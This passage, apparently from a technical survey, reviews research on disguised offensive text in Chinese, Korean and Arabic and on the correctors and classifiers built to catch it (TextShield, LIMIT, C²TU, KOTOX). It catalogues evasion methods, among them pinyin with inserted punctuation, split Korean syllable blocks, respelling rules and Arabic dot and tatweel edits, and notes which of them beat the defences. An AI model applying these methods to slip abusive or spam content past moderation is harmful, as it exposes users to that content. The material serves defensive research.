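The decoder uses beam search, which keeps several partial sentences and picks the one with the highest overall probability. Suppose it gives 堵 a probability of 0.50 and 赌 0.45. Choosing the best character at each step would keep 堵. But if the best continuation of 堵 has a probability of 0.50 and 博 has a probability of 0.95 after 赌, the two-character probabilities are 0.25 and 0.43, so beam search chooses 赌博.

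Li and colleagues trained one translation model for abusive posts and another for pornographic ones, each on 2 million pairs of disguised and original text. Half of the pairs came from film comments on the website Douban and half from the posts for that task. A program applied the six edits to the original text to produce the disguised versions. Training minimises the average of −log p(original | disguised), which raises the probability the model assigns to the original text given the disguised version.

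The classifier's meaning embeddings come from the contexts in which characters occur. Its shape embeddings come from a small convolutional network that processes a 24 × 24 picture of each character. Its sound embeddings come from a program that rewrites the text in pinyin and learns an embedding for each pinyin form. Li and colleagues either joined the three embeddings at the start ("early fusion") or gave each its own network and joined the outputs ("intermediate fusion").

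The TextShield paper describes its defence as one that works with any Chinese classifier without retraining. That is true of the translation model, which only changes the text, but not of the three embeddings, which replace the classifier's input layer. Its experiments used only classifiers trained from scratch.

### Results on clean and disguised posts

Li and colleagues compared TextShield with two ordinary correctors. Pycorrector is an open-source program that uses an n-gram language model, which estimates how probable a character is from the few before it. TextCorrector is a commercial service from Baidu. The table shows results for a CNN that detects abusive posts. Where the classifier has all three embeddings, they are combined by early fusion.

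| Defence | Accuracy on clean posts | Word error rate, synthetic disguises | Word error rate, real disguises | Accuracy, real posts with one altered word | Accuracy, more than three altered words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.198 | 0.292 | 0.488 | 0.458 |
| Pycorrector | 0.84 | 0.223 | 0.319 | 0.491 | 0.490 |
| TextCorrector | 0.85 | 0.181 | 0.291 | 0.498 | 0.457 |
| Embeddings only | 0.85 | | | 0.790 | 0.736 |
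| Translation only | 0.87 | 0.051 | 0.122 | 0.857 | 0.836 |
| Translation and embeddings | 0.86 | 0.051 | 0.122 | 0.923 | 0.906 |

The word error rate is the number of word replacements, deletions and insertions needed to turn a text into the reference text, divided by the number of words in the reference text. At the synthetic rates, a text of 40 words would contain about 8 errors before correction and 2 after the translation model. It would contain about 9 after Pycorrector, which introduced more errors than it removed.

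Correction also lowered accuracy on undisguised posts. Li and colleagues examined the failures and found that both ordinary correctors had mistaken some offensive words for misspellings and replaced them. Insults are rare in well-edited writing, so a corrector that selects probable words can remove the word that would have identified a post as offensive.

The translation model repaired more than 60 per cent of the inserted symbols in the real posts, but under 20 per cent of the sound-alikes in abusive posts and under 30 per cent of those in pornographic posts. The complete system still caught over 90 per cent of the abusive posts. Li and colleagues argue that restoring one or two words is often enough, because the sound and shape embeddings help the classifier with the rest.

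As in the test of AdvGraph on respelled texts, all the real disguised posts were offensive, so the last two columns do not measure false alarms. The clean test set includes harmless posts, but the researchers excluded any with respelled words.

### Attacking the whole system

Li and colleagues attacked TextShield in two ways, allowing at most four changes per text. In the transfer test, they gave the defended classifier 1,000 texts that had already fooled the undefended one. In the adaptive test, the attack queried the complete system, including the corrector, on 2,000 texts that the system had classified correctly. The table gives success rates in per cent for the CNN with intermediate fusion on abusive posts.

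| Defence | Transferred texts | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 86.0 |
| Pycorrector | 74.9 | 83.0 |
| TextCorrector | 92.9 | 78.6 |
| Embeddings only | 37.1 | 62.2 |
| Translation only | 21.9 | 37.5 |
| Translation and embeddings | 8.8 | 21.9 |

Against the full defence, the adaptive attack succeeded two and a half times as often as the transferred texts. It still failed on 78 per cent of texts, and its success rate stayed below 30 per cent when five changes were allowed. The two parts of TextShield complement each other, since neither alone came close to the combined result.

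Successful attacks on the full system needed slightly fewer changes than those on the undefended CNN, 1.93 words instead of 2.19. Li and colleagues found that these attacks involved longer texts, which translation models of this type handle less well. An advertiser might therefore evade the system more easily by making a message longer.

Pinyin remained the most effective disguise, especially when combined with a second alteration, such as a full stop inside a syllable (*du b.o*) or a capital letter (*Du bo*). Li and colleagues suggest undoing the second alteration first and then converting the pinyin into characters. They left white-box attacks to future work.

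The attack succeeded far less often against TextShield than against the four commercial services, where 81 to 94 per cent of its texts got through. The comparison favours TextShield because its classifier was trained on posts from the same collection and its corrector on the attack's edits, while the commercial services had neither advantage. The researchers, some of whom worked at Alibaba, said they were integrating TextShield into the company's service.

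They also tested the design on English film reviews without the sound embeddings. The attack's success rate against the CNN fell from 88.0 to 26.5 per cent.

### Edits outside the training data

TextShield's corrector was trained on the same six kinds of edit that the attack then used. The adaptive attack could choose among them to suit the defence, but could not use any other kind. The results therefore apply to a defender who already knows which kinds of edit to expect.

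The real posts are a partial test of how the translation model handles unfamiliar disguises, since users wrote them without the researchers' program. The model reduced errors by 74 per cent in synthetic disguises (from 0.198 to 0.051) and by 58 per cent in real ones (from 0.292 to 0.122). But nearly all the real disguises fitted the six types, so the smaller reduction mostly reflects new examples of familiar edits. Shuffled characters, emoji and borrowed symbols such as カロ for 加 would be a harder test. The sound and shape embeddings might help with borrowed symbols, but probably not with emoji, which neither look nor sound like the words they replace.

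A direct experiment would leave one of the six edits out of the training pairs and then attack with it. Results from other correctors suggest that the corrector could do much worse on the omitted edit. In *Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025), SCOPE, a corrector trained on ordinary errors, restored disguised offensive sentences with an F1 score of only 6.3. Further training on 2,790 examples with disguised words raised the score only to 27.0.

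### Learning from the corrector's own mistakes

A corrector trained on artificial errors has to handle different ones in use. Feng and colleagues propose LIMIT, a method meant to narrow this gap by adding the corrector's own wrong answers to its training.

It starts from a Chinese version of T5, a model that turns one text into another of any length. The researchers first trained it on 300,000 altered passages from Chinese Wikipedia, with about 15 per cent of the characters changed. The changes included replacing characters with lookalikes, sound-alikes, pinyin or initials, as well as splitting, inserting and deleting characters.

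During self-correcting adversarial training, the model writes 12 different corrections of each sentence. A program ranks them by how closely they match the right answer. For each pair, the loss then takes roughly this form:

max(0, 0.01 + s(worse) − s(better))

Here *s* is the similarity between the model's representations of a correction and of the input. If the worse correction has a similarity of 0.85 and the better one 0.80, the loss is 0.06, and training pushes the better correction's score above the worse one's. The "adversarial" examples come from the model itself, not from an attacker.

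LIMIT also changes how the model chooses its output. At each step it adds a similarity term to the ordinary log probability:

score = log p + α × similarity to the input

Suppose α = 0.5 and a model is choosing between 生 and 员 as the last character of 服务生 ("waiter"), which is correct but less common than 服务员. If 员 has a log probability of −0.5 and a similarity of 0.2, its score is −0.40. If 生 has a log probability of −0.7 and a similarity of 0.9, its score is −0.25, which is higher, so the original word stays.

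The next table gives F1 scores for correction. In the last column, the mixture also includes insertions, deletions, reversed characters and Unicode lookalikes. PROTECT is an earlier corrector by the same group.

| Corrector | Full pinyin | Initials | Split characters | Mixture | Wider mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 33.0 | 43.0 | 54.4 | 28.3 | 15.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples | 22.1 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 19.4 | 11.0 |
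| PROTECT, fully trained | 82.1 | 57.7 | 91.8 | 71.2 | 59.6 |
| LIMIT | 84.6 | 63.5 | 93.2 | 81.2 | 66.8 |

Split characters are the easiest for LIMIT, probably because the parts nearly determine the original character. Initials leave much more to guess. The wider mixture lowers every score, although it has its own training set of nearly 27,000 examples.

Adding the model's mistakes to fine-tuning, the idea in the paper's title, improved correction less than adding the similarity term, which affects the choice of output. On the mixture, ordinary fine-tuning scored 75.2, adding the mistakes raised this to 75.6, and adding the similarity term raised it to 81.2. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the mistakes helped more, adding 1.3 points compared with 0.3 for the similarity term.

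Better correction also did not guarantee much better classification. On a disguised version of COLD, a set of offensive and harmless Chinese posts, LIMIT raised BERT's accuracy from 80.5 to 82.4 per cent. BERT's accuracy on the clean posts was 93.1 per cent, so LIMIT recovered only about a seventh of the accuracy lost to the disguises. On a question-matching test, it recovered none of the loss.

### Restoring words from a list

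In *Breaking the Cloak!*, Ma and colleagues present C²TU, which looks only for disguised versions of words on a list of offensive terms instead of trying to correct the whole text. The method needs no training or prompt.

The program first builds a graph that links characters that are exact or near homophones, ignoring tone. It then compares every short string in a post with every listed word of the same length. If the graph links the characters at each position, the string is a candidate. For example, 辣鸡 (*là jī*, "spicy chicken") matches 垃圾 (*lā jī*, "rubbish"), which it often disguises in Chinese posts. But 干净 (*gān jìng*, "clean") also matches 杠精 (*gàng jīng*, a person who argues about everything), so the program needs a second step to rule out false matches.

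A language model then compares the original sentence X with the version X′ that contains the listed word:

D = log P(X) − log P(X′)

The program replaces the string when D is negative, meaning that the language model assigns X′ a higher probability. With invented numbers, "this phone is spicy chicken" might have a log probability of −30 and "this phone is rubbish" −24, so D is −6 and the program restores "rubbish". For 这家的辣鸡很好吃 ("the spicy chicken here is delicious"), the original might have a log probability of −28 and the replacement −37, so D is 9 and the program leaves the text unchanged.

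A large language model predicts text from left to right, so the program scores the whole sentence to take account of the words that come after the suspect one. In the restaurant example, many words could follow the text before 辣鸡, and the word that settles the meaning, "delicious", comes later. Ma and colleagues prove that comparing whole sentences gives the same result as comparing the two words given all the surrounding text, because the terms for that text cancel out. A version that used only the preceding words did worse. The program replaces one word at a time, starting with the most negative D, and then recalculates D for the remaining words, because each restored word changes their context.

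The table shows F1 scores for restoring complete sentences. A sentence counts as restored only if the program corrects every disguised character and changes nothing else.

| Method | ToxiCloakCN | COLD |
|---|---|---|
| Replace every match, no language model | 2.8 | 64.0 |
| SCOPE with extra training | 27.0 | 59.2 |
| Simple-CSC | 41.3 | 57.4 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 16.0 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 20.2 | 32.0 |
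| C²TU with BERT | 58.5 | 82.6 |
| C²TU with Baichuan2-7B | 70.0 | 88.5 |

Simple-CSC is a spelling corrector that uses a large language model only to score possible corrections. C²TU outperforms it with a smaller model from the same family, but the tests favor C²TU considerably. ToxiCloakCN's creators chose which words to disguise from a list of offensive terms, and C²TU searches for terms from a cleaned-up version of that list. Ma and colleagues disguised the COLD posts themselves, using the list they then gave C²TU. A platform's list would never match its users' vocabulary so closely, and C²TU cannot restore words missing from its list. It also cannot handle split characters or emoji.

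The graph is easier to replace than the list. When Ma and colleagues replaced it with a graph of lookalike characters, C²TU exactly restored 94.9 per cent of sentences disguised by shape, compared with 67.9 per cent for Simple-CSC. Using a much larger sound graph, covering nearly 21,000 characters, lowered the F1 score on ToxiCloakCN only from 70.0 to 68.4.

### Large language models as correctors

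Large language models are poor at spelling correction for reasons unrelated to disguises, three of which Liu and colleagues illustrate in their survey. The models change the length of a sentence, for instance by adding "Revised sentence:" before it. They replace correct words with more common ones, such as 服务生 with 服务员. They also often overlook how words sound. Given 生学宴, a misspelling of 升学宴 (*shēngxué yàn*, a party for a student who has been admitted to a school or university), a model wrote 生日宴, "birthday party". Readers have no reason to suspect this error because the result is fluent and plausible.

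Some of the low scores for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 probably reflect the strict scoring. Ma and colleagues told both models to keep the length unchanged and return only the sentence, and they counted any other answer to a disguised sentence as a failure. A human check of 200 sentences gave the three best methods higher figures than exact matching did. The evaluators found no remaining disguise in 89 per cent of sentences from C²TU with Baichuan2 and 77 per cent from Simple-CSC, compared with 81 and 64 per cent under exact matching. The check did not include output from GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.

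GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also date from 2024, and current models are much stronger. Newer models did not improve C²TU, however. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 7 billion parameters scored 64.8 and 66.7 on ToxiCloakCN, below the older Baichuan2's 70.0. They identified disguised characters somewhat better than Baichuan2 but restored fewer complete sentences.

A model that flags disguised posts well may still correct them poorly. DeepSeek-V3, like GPT-4o-mini, flagged many more split words once Yang and colleagues put ten examples in its prompt, but it misread 70 per cent of them. If a platform had used it to rewrite posts for another classifier, many of those misreadings would have gone into the text.

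### When a correction does harm

The main objection to correction is that it can damage harmless text or remove the evidence a classifier needs. Pycorrector removed such evidence when it changed insults into ordinary words. C²TU risks damaging harmless text, because every replacement it makes inserts a word from a list of offensive terms.

Without the language model, C²TU's matching step wrongly changed 18.74 per cent of the characters in ToxiCloakCN, and only 9.7 per cent of its proposed corrections were right. Short entries cause most of these errors, since a one-character word matches every character that sounds like it. With Baichuan2 as the filter, precision rose to 90.4 per cent, while recall fell from 77.8 to 64.1 per cent. Ma and colleagues accept the lower recall to protect legitimate posts.

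The filter still wrongly changed 0.18 per cent of characters in ToxiCloakCN and 0.02 per cent in COLD. If each wrong replacement affects one or two characters, a million 40-character posts would contain about 36,000 to 72,000 wrong replacements at the first rate and 4,000 to 8,000 at the second. Some would be in posts that are offensive anyway, and ordinary posts might contain fewer near matches than these datasets, which researchers assembled to study offensive language.

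Ma and colleagues say a person should check everything the system flags. One person checking 50 posts a minute, the speed Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues assumed for Weibo's reviewers, would need 12 to 24 hours to get through the false insertions at the higher rate and under three hours at the lower one. Human review is therefore a realistic safeguard only if the filter performs about as well on a platform's own posts as it did on COLD.

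Feng and colleagues count both unnecessary changes and missed errors. On the full-pinyin test, an ordinarily trained corrector made 151 unnecessary changes and missed 636 errors, while LIMIT made 43 and missed 149. On initials, LIMIT had a higher F1 score than PROTECT but was riskier for clean text, making 31 unnecessary changes to PROTECT's 22.

Their classification results don't show how much harm such changes do. BERT's accuracy on clean text is the same to one decimal place with and without LIMIT on all five Chinese tasks. A corrector that rewrote even a few clean texts would probably have shifted at least one of these figures, so the researchers may have applied it only to the altered texts. A platform cannot do that, because it doesn't know in advance which posts have been altered. TextShield's accuracy on clean text is better evidence, since its corrector processed every post. In the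 version with intermediate fusion, the CNN scored 0.88 both with and without the defence.

A perfect correction can also remove a useful signal. Li and colleagues reproduce an advertisement on WeChat that contains 茄莪薇芯, a disguise of 加我微信 ("add me on WeChat"). The first three characters are the originals with the grass component 艹 on top, and the last sounds nearly the same as 信. Friends send each other the plain phrase every day. The disguise makes the advertisement suspicious, and a corrector that restores the plain phrase removes that evidence.

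One remedy is to keep the original text alongside the corrected version, as Xiong and colleagues' CHANGE does. TextShield's classifier, by contrast, receives only the translation model's output. A platform could get a similar effect to CHANGE's by classifying each version separately and sending a post to a reviewer when the labels differ.

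## Breaking up and respelling Korean syllables

An attacker has more freedom in Korean than in Chinese. An attacker can swap the components of a Chinese character only if the result is an existing character, but can use any of the 11,172 Korean syllable blocks, even one that no Korean word contains. The attacker can also leave the letters of a block unjoined, as in ㅎㅏㄴ국 for 한국 (*Hanguk*, "Korea").

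### How a computer stores a syllable block

Unicode numbers the initial consonants from 0 to 18, the vowels from 0 to 20 and the final consonants from 1 to 27, with 0 for no final. The code point of a block is

0xAC00 + (initial × 21 + vowel) × 28 + final

The prefix 0x marks a number in base 16, so 0xAC00 is 44,032, the code point of the first block, 가. In 한, ㅎ is initial 18, ㅏ is vowel 0 and ㄴ is final 4, so the second part of the sum is (18 × 21 + 0) × 28 + 4 = 10,588. Adding 44,032 gives 54,620, the code point of 한, which is written U+D55C in base 16.

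Division reverses the calculation. Dividing 10,588 by 588 (21 × 28) gives 18 with a remainder of 4, and dividing that remainder by 28 gives 0 with a remainder of 4, which recovers 18, 0 and 4. A program can therefore take apart or rebuild any block by arithmetic, whereas it needs a table of components for Chinese characters.

### Why normalization does not rebuild loose letters

Unicode also encodes the jamo separately, in more than one set. Conjoining jamo have different code points for a consonant at the start of a syllable and the same consonant at the end. Compatibility jamo, which a Korean keyboard produces when someone types a letter on its own, come from an older national standard and have one code point per consonant. Unicode normalization treats the two sets differently:

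| How the writer enters 한 | Code points | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made block | U+D55C | 한 | 한 |
| Conjoining jamo | U+1112, U+1161, U+11AB | 한 | 한 |
| Keyboard jamo | U+314E, U+314F, U+3134 | ㅎㅏㄴ | 하 and a loose initial ㄴ |

NFC normalization leaves Korean keyboard letters unchanged. NFKC replaces them with conjoining jamo, but it always turns ㄴ into the initial form, U+1102. Unicode's composition rule accepts a letter as a final consonant only if its code point lies between U+11A8 and U+11C2, so ㅎ and ㅏ join into 하 and the ㄴ stays outside the block. A filter that looks for 한국 will therefore miss ㅎㅏㄴㄱㅜㄱ after either normalization.

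In the draft technical note *Auxiliary character decompositions for supporting Hangul*, Karlsson (2006) argues that NFKC gives incorrect results for these letters. The Unicode Consortium does not change normalization forms for existing characters, so he proposed extra conversion tables in which a letter's replacement depends on its position in the syllable.

Korean input software groups letters into syllables as a person types. In an example from the Unicode Consortium, a typist enters *m*, *e*, *n*, *s* and *a*. No Korean syllable begins with *ns*, so the software attaches the *n* to the first syllable and produces *men* and *sa*. A moderation system could apply the same rule to loose letters and turn ㅎㅏㄴㄱㅜㄱ into 한국. But it would also wrongly combine letters that people write separately for other reasons. Koreans type ㅋㅋ for laughter, and the rule would turn 가ㅋㅋ ("go, haha") into 갘ㅋ.

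### Ways of respelling a word

*Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how Korean linguists collected disguised texts from Agoda, Google Maps and Booking.com and sorted the changes into five categories with 17 rules. The table gives some of the paper's milder examples for four of the categories.

| Category | Change | Original | Respelled |
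|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Exchange similar consonants and vowels | 한국인 여러분 ("fellow Koreans") | 헌쿡인 열어분 |
| Sound | Add a final consonant | 호스트 ("host") | 홋스트 |
| Sound | Move a final consonant to the next block | 들어봐 ("listen") | 드러봐 |
| Shape | Use a block that looks similar | 귀엽다 ("cute") | 커엽다 |
| Shape | Use Latin letters that look like jamo | 야구 ("baseball") | OF구 |
| Shape | Turn the word upside down | 눈물 ("tears") | 룸곡 |
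| Other scripts | Use a Chinese character for its Korean sound | 수상해 ("suspicious") | 水상해 |
| Other scripts | Use Latin letters for their sound | 망했다고 ("that it failed") | mang했다고 |
| Other scripts | Write a foreign phrase in Korean letters | 가지 말고 ("don't go") | 돈트 고 |
| Order and spacing | Move the spaces | 화장실 더럽고 별로 ("toilet dirty, not great") | 화장 실더럽 고별로 |
| Order and spacing | Reorder the syllables | 외국여행 ("trip abroad") | 외여국행 |

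In the fifth category, writers put hearts, brackets or emoticons around words to soften the tone.

Korean spelling and pronunciation make respellings based on sound easy to read. Many consonants come in groups of three, such as ㄱ, ㄲ and ㅋ, which sound alike enough for a reader to accept one for another. When a block ends in a consonant and the next begins with the silent letter ㅇ, speakers carry the consonant over to the next block. They say 들어 (*deul-eo*) as *deu-reo*, which can be spelled 드러. The respelling also works in reverse, so 버블 ("bubble") can become 법을, which means "the law" as the object of a sentence.

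Koreans also abbreviate words to their initial consonants, for example ㄱㅅ for 감사 (*gamsa*, "thanks"). Each initial consonant can begin 588 syllable blocks, so ㄱㅅ could stand for 588², or 345,744, pairs of blocks. Only a few of those pairs are words, but they include 가수 ("singer") and 검색 ("search"), so a reader has to know the convention or infer the word from context. None of the 17 rules covers this kind of abbreviation.

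### What the tokenizer passes to the model

Yu, Choi and Kim (2024), in *Don't be a Fool*, studied eight edits that Koreans use to get offensive comments past filters. The edits insert something into a word, copy a sound from one syllable block to its neighbour, or break a block into letters. The next table shows how a Korean BERT model's tokenizer splits 쓰레기 같은 ("like rubbish") after seven of these edits, with a slash between tokens.

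| Edit | Text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 쓰레기 같은 | 쓰레기 / 같 / 은 |
| Insert a symbol | 쓰@레기 같은 | 쓰 / @ / 레 / 기 / 같 / 은 |
| Insert laughter | 씈ㅋㅋㅋ레기 같은 | unknown / 같 / 은 |
| Copy an initial back as a final | 쓸레기 같은 | 쓸 / 레기 / 같 / 은 |
| Repeat a vowel in a new block | 쓰레에기 같은 | 쓰 / 레 / 에 / 기 / 같 / 은 |
| Move a final to the next block | 쓰레기 가튼 | 쓰레기 / 가 / 튼 |
| Write a final separately | 쓰레기 가ㅌ은 | 쓰레기 / 가 / ㅌ / 은 |
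| Break up a whole block | ㅆㅡ레기 같은 | unknown / 같 / 은 |

Most edits replace a familiar token with several less informative ones. Breaking up the first block of 쓰레기 ("trash") does more damage, because BERT's tokenizer outputs "unknown" for a whole word if it cannot match one part of it. The model then loses the unchanged 레기 as well as 쓰.

### Random edits and the layers of BERT

To measure the effect, Yu and colleagues combined two sets of Korean comments labelled for offensiveness and trained classifiers on unaltered text. They then altered 30, 60 or 90 per cent of the words in each test comment, choosing one edit per word at random, whereas Argot searches for the most damaging edit.

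Their defence changes which part of BERT the classifier uses. BERT places a marker at the start of each text, and each of its 12 layers updates the marker's vector with information from the tokens. A classifier normally uses the vector from the last layer only. Yu and colleagues tried four ways to combine layers, and the most successful with an ordinary Korean BERT was the simplest:

v = h₁ + h₁₂

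Here h₁ and h₁₂ are the marker's vectors after the first and last layers. If h₁ begins (0.5, −0.3) and h₁₂ begins (0.2, 0.9), v begins (0.7, 0.6). Another method, max pooling, takes the largest of the 12 values at each position. Neither method requires training on altered text.

The table gives macro F1 scores.

| Model | Unaltered | 30% of words | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT pretrained on clean Korean | 78.6 | 75.2 | 68.0 | 62.4 |
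| The same, first and last layers | 79.2 | 77.0 | 71.2 | 65.5 |
| BERT pretrained on online comments | 79.6 | 77.2 | 71.3 | 67.0 |
| The same, max pooling | 80.2 | 77.6 | 73.6 | 71.1 |
| DeBERTaV3 | 80.2 | 76.5 | 70.4 | 65.0 |
| The same, first and last layers | 80.0 | 75.9 | 70.7 | 65.7 |
| Multilingual model | 72.4 | 67.9 | 60.9 | 55.8 |

Adding the first layer raised the score of the BERT pretrained only on clean text by about 3 points at the two higher rates, roughly as much as pretraining on messy online comments did. That model still lost almost 14 points when 90 per cent of the words changed. DeBERTaV3, a newer design, gained almost nothing. Max pooling helped the BERT that had seen comments but not the clean one, so developers would have to test which method suits their model.

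Yu and colleagues explain the gain by differences between layers. Late layers represent the meaning of the whole text, including whether it is offensive, while early layers stay closer to the tokens as written. A broken word may lose its meaning in the later layers, and adding the first layer gives the classifier more information about the word's pieces. Their test supports this only weakly. They gave high starting weights to the first and last few layers in one version and to the middle layers in another. The first version scored 0.5 to 1.4 points higher on altered text, but both did worse than ordinary BERT.

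With 60 per cent of the words altered, the clean BERT scored 70.7 when all the edits were insertions, 70.3 when they were copied sounds and 65.7 when they were broken blocks. Yu and colleagues conclude that edits specific to Korean are harder to handle than inserted symbols. Broken blocks were harder, but copied sounds are just as specific to Korean and were barely harder than insertions. The tokenizer's "unknown" output may explain the difference better.

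### Training a detector on respelled sentences

Lee and colleagues used their 17 rules to build KOTOX, a dataset for training and testing. They started with 7,555 sentence pairs from an existing Korean collection, each with a neutral sentence and a toxic version that a language model had written. Three native speakers checked every pair and agreed that 5,160 were sound. Removing very short sentences and keeping one toxic version of each neutral sentence left 2,294 pairs.

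A program then made three respelled copies of each pair, applying two rules for the easy copy, three for the normal one and four for the hard one. It picked a rule at random, applied it to both sentences, and tried another if the result failed an automatic check. Each rule targeted 30 or 50 per cent of the words or word parts in a sentence. OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano carried out the two rules that require understanding the sentence, such as writing "don't go" in Korean letters. The process produced 6,882 respelled pairs, 690 of them in the test set. The sizes of the training, validation and test sets are all multiples of three, which suggests that all three copies of a pair went into the same set and that the models had not seen the test sentences before.

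The table gives F1 scores for three existing toxicity detectors after further training. The score before each slash is for the original sentences, and the score after it is for the respelled ones.

| Further training | HateBERT (English) | RoBERTa (English) | XLM-R (multilingual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6 / 36.3 | 33.3 / 33.6 | 79.3 / 56.8 |
| Original sentences | 76.7 / 65.9 | 91.9 / 70.0 | 95.1 / 53.7 |
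| Respelled sentences | 77.2 / 71.7 | 92.0 / 85.0 | 96.3 / 89.6 |
| Both | 78.4 / 71.3 | 92.7 / 86.9 | 96.2 / 88.1 |

Training on respelled sentences raised every model's score on such sentences by 6 to 36 points without lowering its score on the originals. The largest gain is uncertain. For XLM-R trained on original sentences, the paper reports an average of 95.06 with a standard deviation of 47.56, which is impossible for three runs on a scale that ends at 100. At least one of those figures is wrong, so the reported fall to 53.7 on respelled sentences may also be wrong. RoBERTa's fall from 91.9 to 70.0 is better evidence that training on ordinary Korean does not prepare a detector for disguised Korean.

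HateBERT's scores by difficulty show how the number of rules matters:

| HateBERT trained on | No respelling | Two rules | Three rules | Four rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 76.7 | 69.9 | 64.5 | 63.0 |
| Sentences with two rules | 77.1 | 72.3 | 68.6 | 66.3 |
| All respelled sentences | 77.2 | 72.3 | 70.6 | 72.0 |

A detector trained on the originals does worse with each added rule, but one trained on all levels does about equally well on each. As in the tests of TextShield, the same rules produced the training and test sentences, so the results do not show how the detectors would handle a new method, such as writing only initials.

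HateBERT was wrong on 27 per cent of sentences with sound changes, 29 per cent of those with changes of shape or script, 35 per cent of those with altered order or spacing and 36 per cent of those with decorative symbols. These figures are rough because every sentence contains at least two changes, often from different categories.

### Restoring and detoxifying the text

Lee and colleagues also asked large language models to restore the ordinary spelling of neutral sentences. They tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the Korean models EXAONE 3.5 and Bllossom, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In a harder task, the models had to both restore a toxic sentence and make it polite. They scored the outputs with chrF, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short character sequences an output shares with a reference text.

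| Model | Restore: no examples | Restore: five examples | Restore: fine-tuned | Restore and detoxify: five examples | Restore and detoxify: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 15.3 | 19.4 | 36.3 | 10.1 | 15.1 |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 7.6 | 14.4 | 34.4 | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Bllossom | 14.1 | 21.1 | 40.0 | 11.0 | 16.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.8 | 52.6 | not tested | 23.1 | not tested |

Three native speakers restored 500 of the test sentences and averaged 82.1. This is stronger evidence that the respellings are readable than a rating would be, because the readers had to write out what they understood. They also scored well above the models, though current models are stronger than GPT-4.1 and may have narrowed the gap.

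Low scores in the detoxifying task are less informative because there are many ways to make a sentence polite, and the reference is only one of them. The researchers therefore also measured toxicity with Perspective, Google's automatic toxicity rater. Including five examples in the prompt made all four models' outputs slightly more toxic. Lee and colleagues found that the models often recovered the original wording, including the insult. After fine-tuning, about 80 per cent of Qwen2.5's outputs were still closer to the toxic original than to the polite reference.

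When a fine-tuned model failed to restore a word, it usually produced fluent Korean with the wrong meaning. Disguised characters remained in only 1 per cent of Qwen2.5's outputs. The model changed 맹운 맛, a respelling of 매운 맛 ("spicy taste") with one added consonant, to 맛있는 ("tasty"). It changed 넺픐맄ㅅㅡ, a disguised 넷플릭스 ("Netflix"), to 내부 ("inside"). It scored lowest on sequences of loose letters and foreign symbols like this one, at 34.6, compared with 52.7 for sentences with added initial consonants. A program that applies the syllable formula could remove part of the difficulty by turning ㅅㅡ back into 스 before the model processes the word.

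The fine-tuned models also did worse on 144 real disguised reviews from travel and map sites. Qwen2.5's score fell from 36.3 to 22.0, Bllossom's from 40.0 to 30.6 and EXAONE's from 34.4 to 29.4, though Lee and colleagues call the drop slight. All three still scored higher than their versions without fine-tuning, so training on artificial respellings helped with real ones.

### Models that read letters or bytes

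Neither study tested a model that reads jamo or bytes, although the structure of Korean suggests that such a model could cope better. If a program breaks every block into letters and gives each consonant the same symbol wherever it appears, 한국 and ㅎㅏㄴ국 both become ㅎㅏㄴㄱㅜㄱ without any training. 들어봐 and its respelling 드러봐 become ㄷㅡㄹㅇㅓㅂㅘ and ㄷㅡㄹㅓㅂㅘ, which differ only by the silent ㅇ. However, the sequence becomes two to three times as long, and the program does not help with 水상해 or 돈트 고.

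Reading text as bytes would help a model with an added final consonant, but not with a syllable split into keyboard letters. In UTF-8, 하 is ED 95 98 and 한 is ED 95 9C, so adding a final consonant usually changes only the syllable's last byte. The keyboard letters ㅎㅏㄴ take nine bytes, E3 85 8E E3 85 8F E3 84 B4, none of which appear in 한. A byte model would have to learn from examples that ㅎㅏㄴ and 한 spell the same syllable.

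## Diacritics, dots and stretched letters in Arabic

Arabic writers can leave out parts of a word or add optional ones. Without the optional vowel marks, for example, كتب can be read as either *kataba* ("he wrote") or *kutub* ("books"). An attacker can use vowel marks, dots, informal letter forms and stretched joins to change the characters a computer stores while keeping the word recognisable.

| Change | Example | What a reader notices | What the tokenizer receives |
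|---|---|---|---|
| Add diacritics | كتب becomes كَتَبَ ("he wrote") | Unusually careful spelling | Six code points instead of three |
| Remove dots | بنت ("girl") becomes ٮٮٮ | An odd, old-fashioned look | Letters outside the modern alphabet |
| Change dots | ممتع ("interesting") becomes مميع | A misspelling | A different ordinary letter |
| Exchange letter forms | إقامة ("a stay") becomes اقامه | Informal spelling, or nothing | Two different ordinary letters |
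| Insert tatweel | جميل ("beautiful") becomes جمـــيل | Emphasis or decoration | Three extra code points inside the word |

Unicode normalization does not undo any of these changes. NFC puts two marks on the same letter into a fixed order and joins an alif (ا) and a separately typed hamza (the sign for a glottal stop) into أ. NFKC also replaces old codes for the joined shapes of letters with the ordinary letters. But both forms keep marks, dots and tatweel, and neither turns ب, ت or ث into one another, although only their dots differ.

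Diacritics are rare in most everyday writing. *Do Diacritics Matter?* (Inoue, Alhafni and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing at least one mark on 82.6 per cent of words in children's texts but only 1.3 per cent in news. The tokenizers of large language models therefore handle them poorly. GPT-4o's tokenizer averages 2.4 tokens per word without marks and 6.3 with full marks. For Jais 2, a model built mainly for Arabic, the figures are 1.9 and 10.1. Only five entries in Jais 2's vocabulary contain a diacritic, so its tokenizer splits most marks into bytes.

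Inoue and colleagues tested nine models, which handled the few diacritics that occur naturally well but did worse on three sets of Arabic questions after a program added full diacritics. The program adds the correct diacritics to only 88.9 per cent of words, so its errors may explain part of the drop.

### Swapping letters that learners confuse

Basemah Alshemali and Jugal Kalita published the first attacks designed for Arabic classifiers. In 2019 they broke the grammatical agreement between nouns and adjectives, which can be done by changing a single letter. In قصة جميلة ("a beautiful story"), both words end in the feminine ة, and dropping it from the adjective creates an obvious mistake but doesn't change the meaning.

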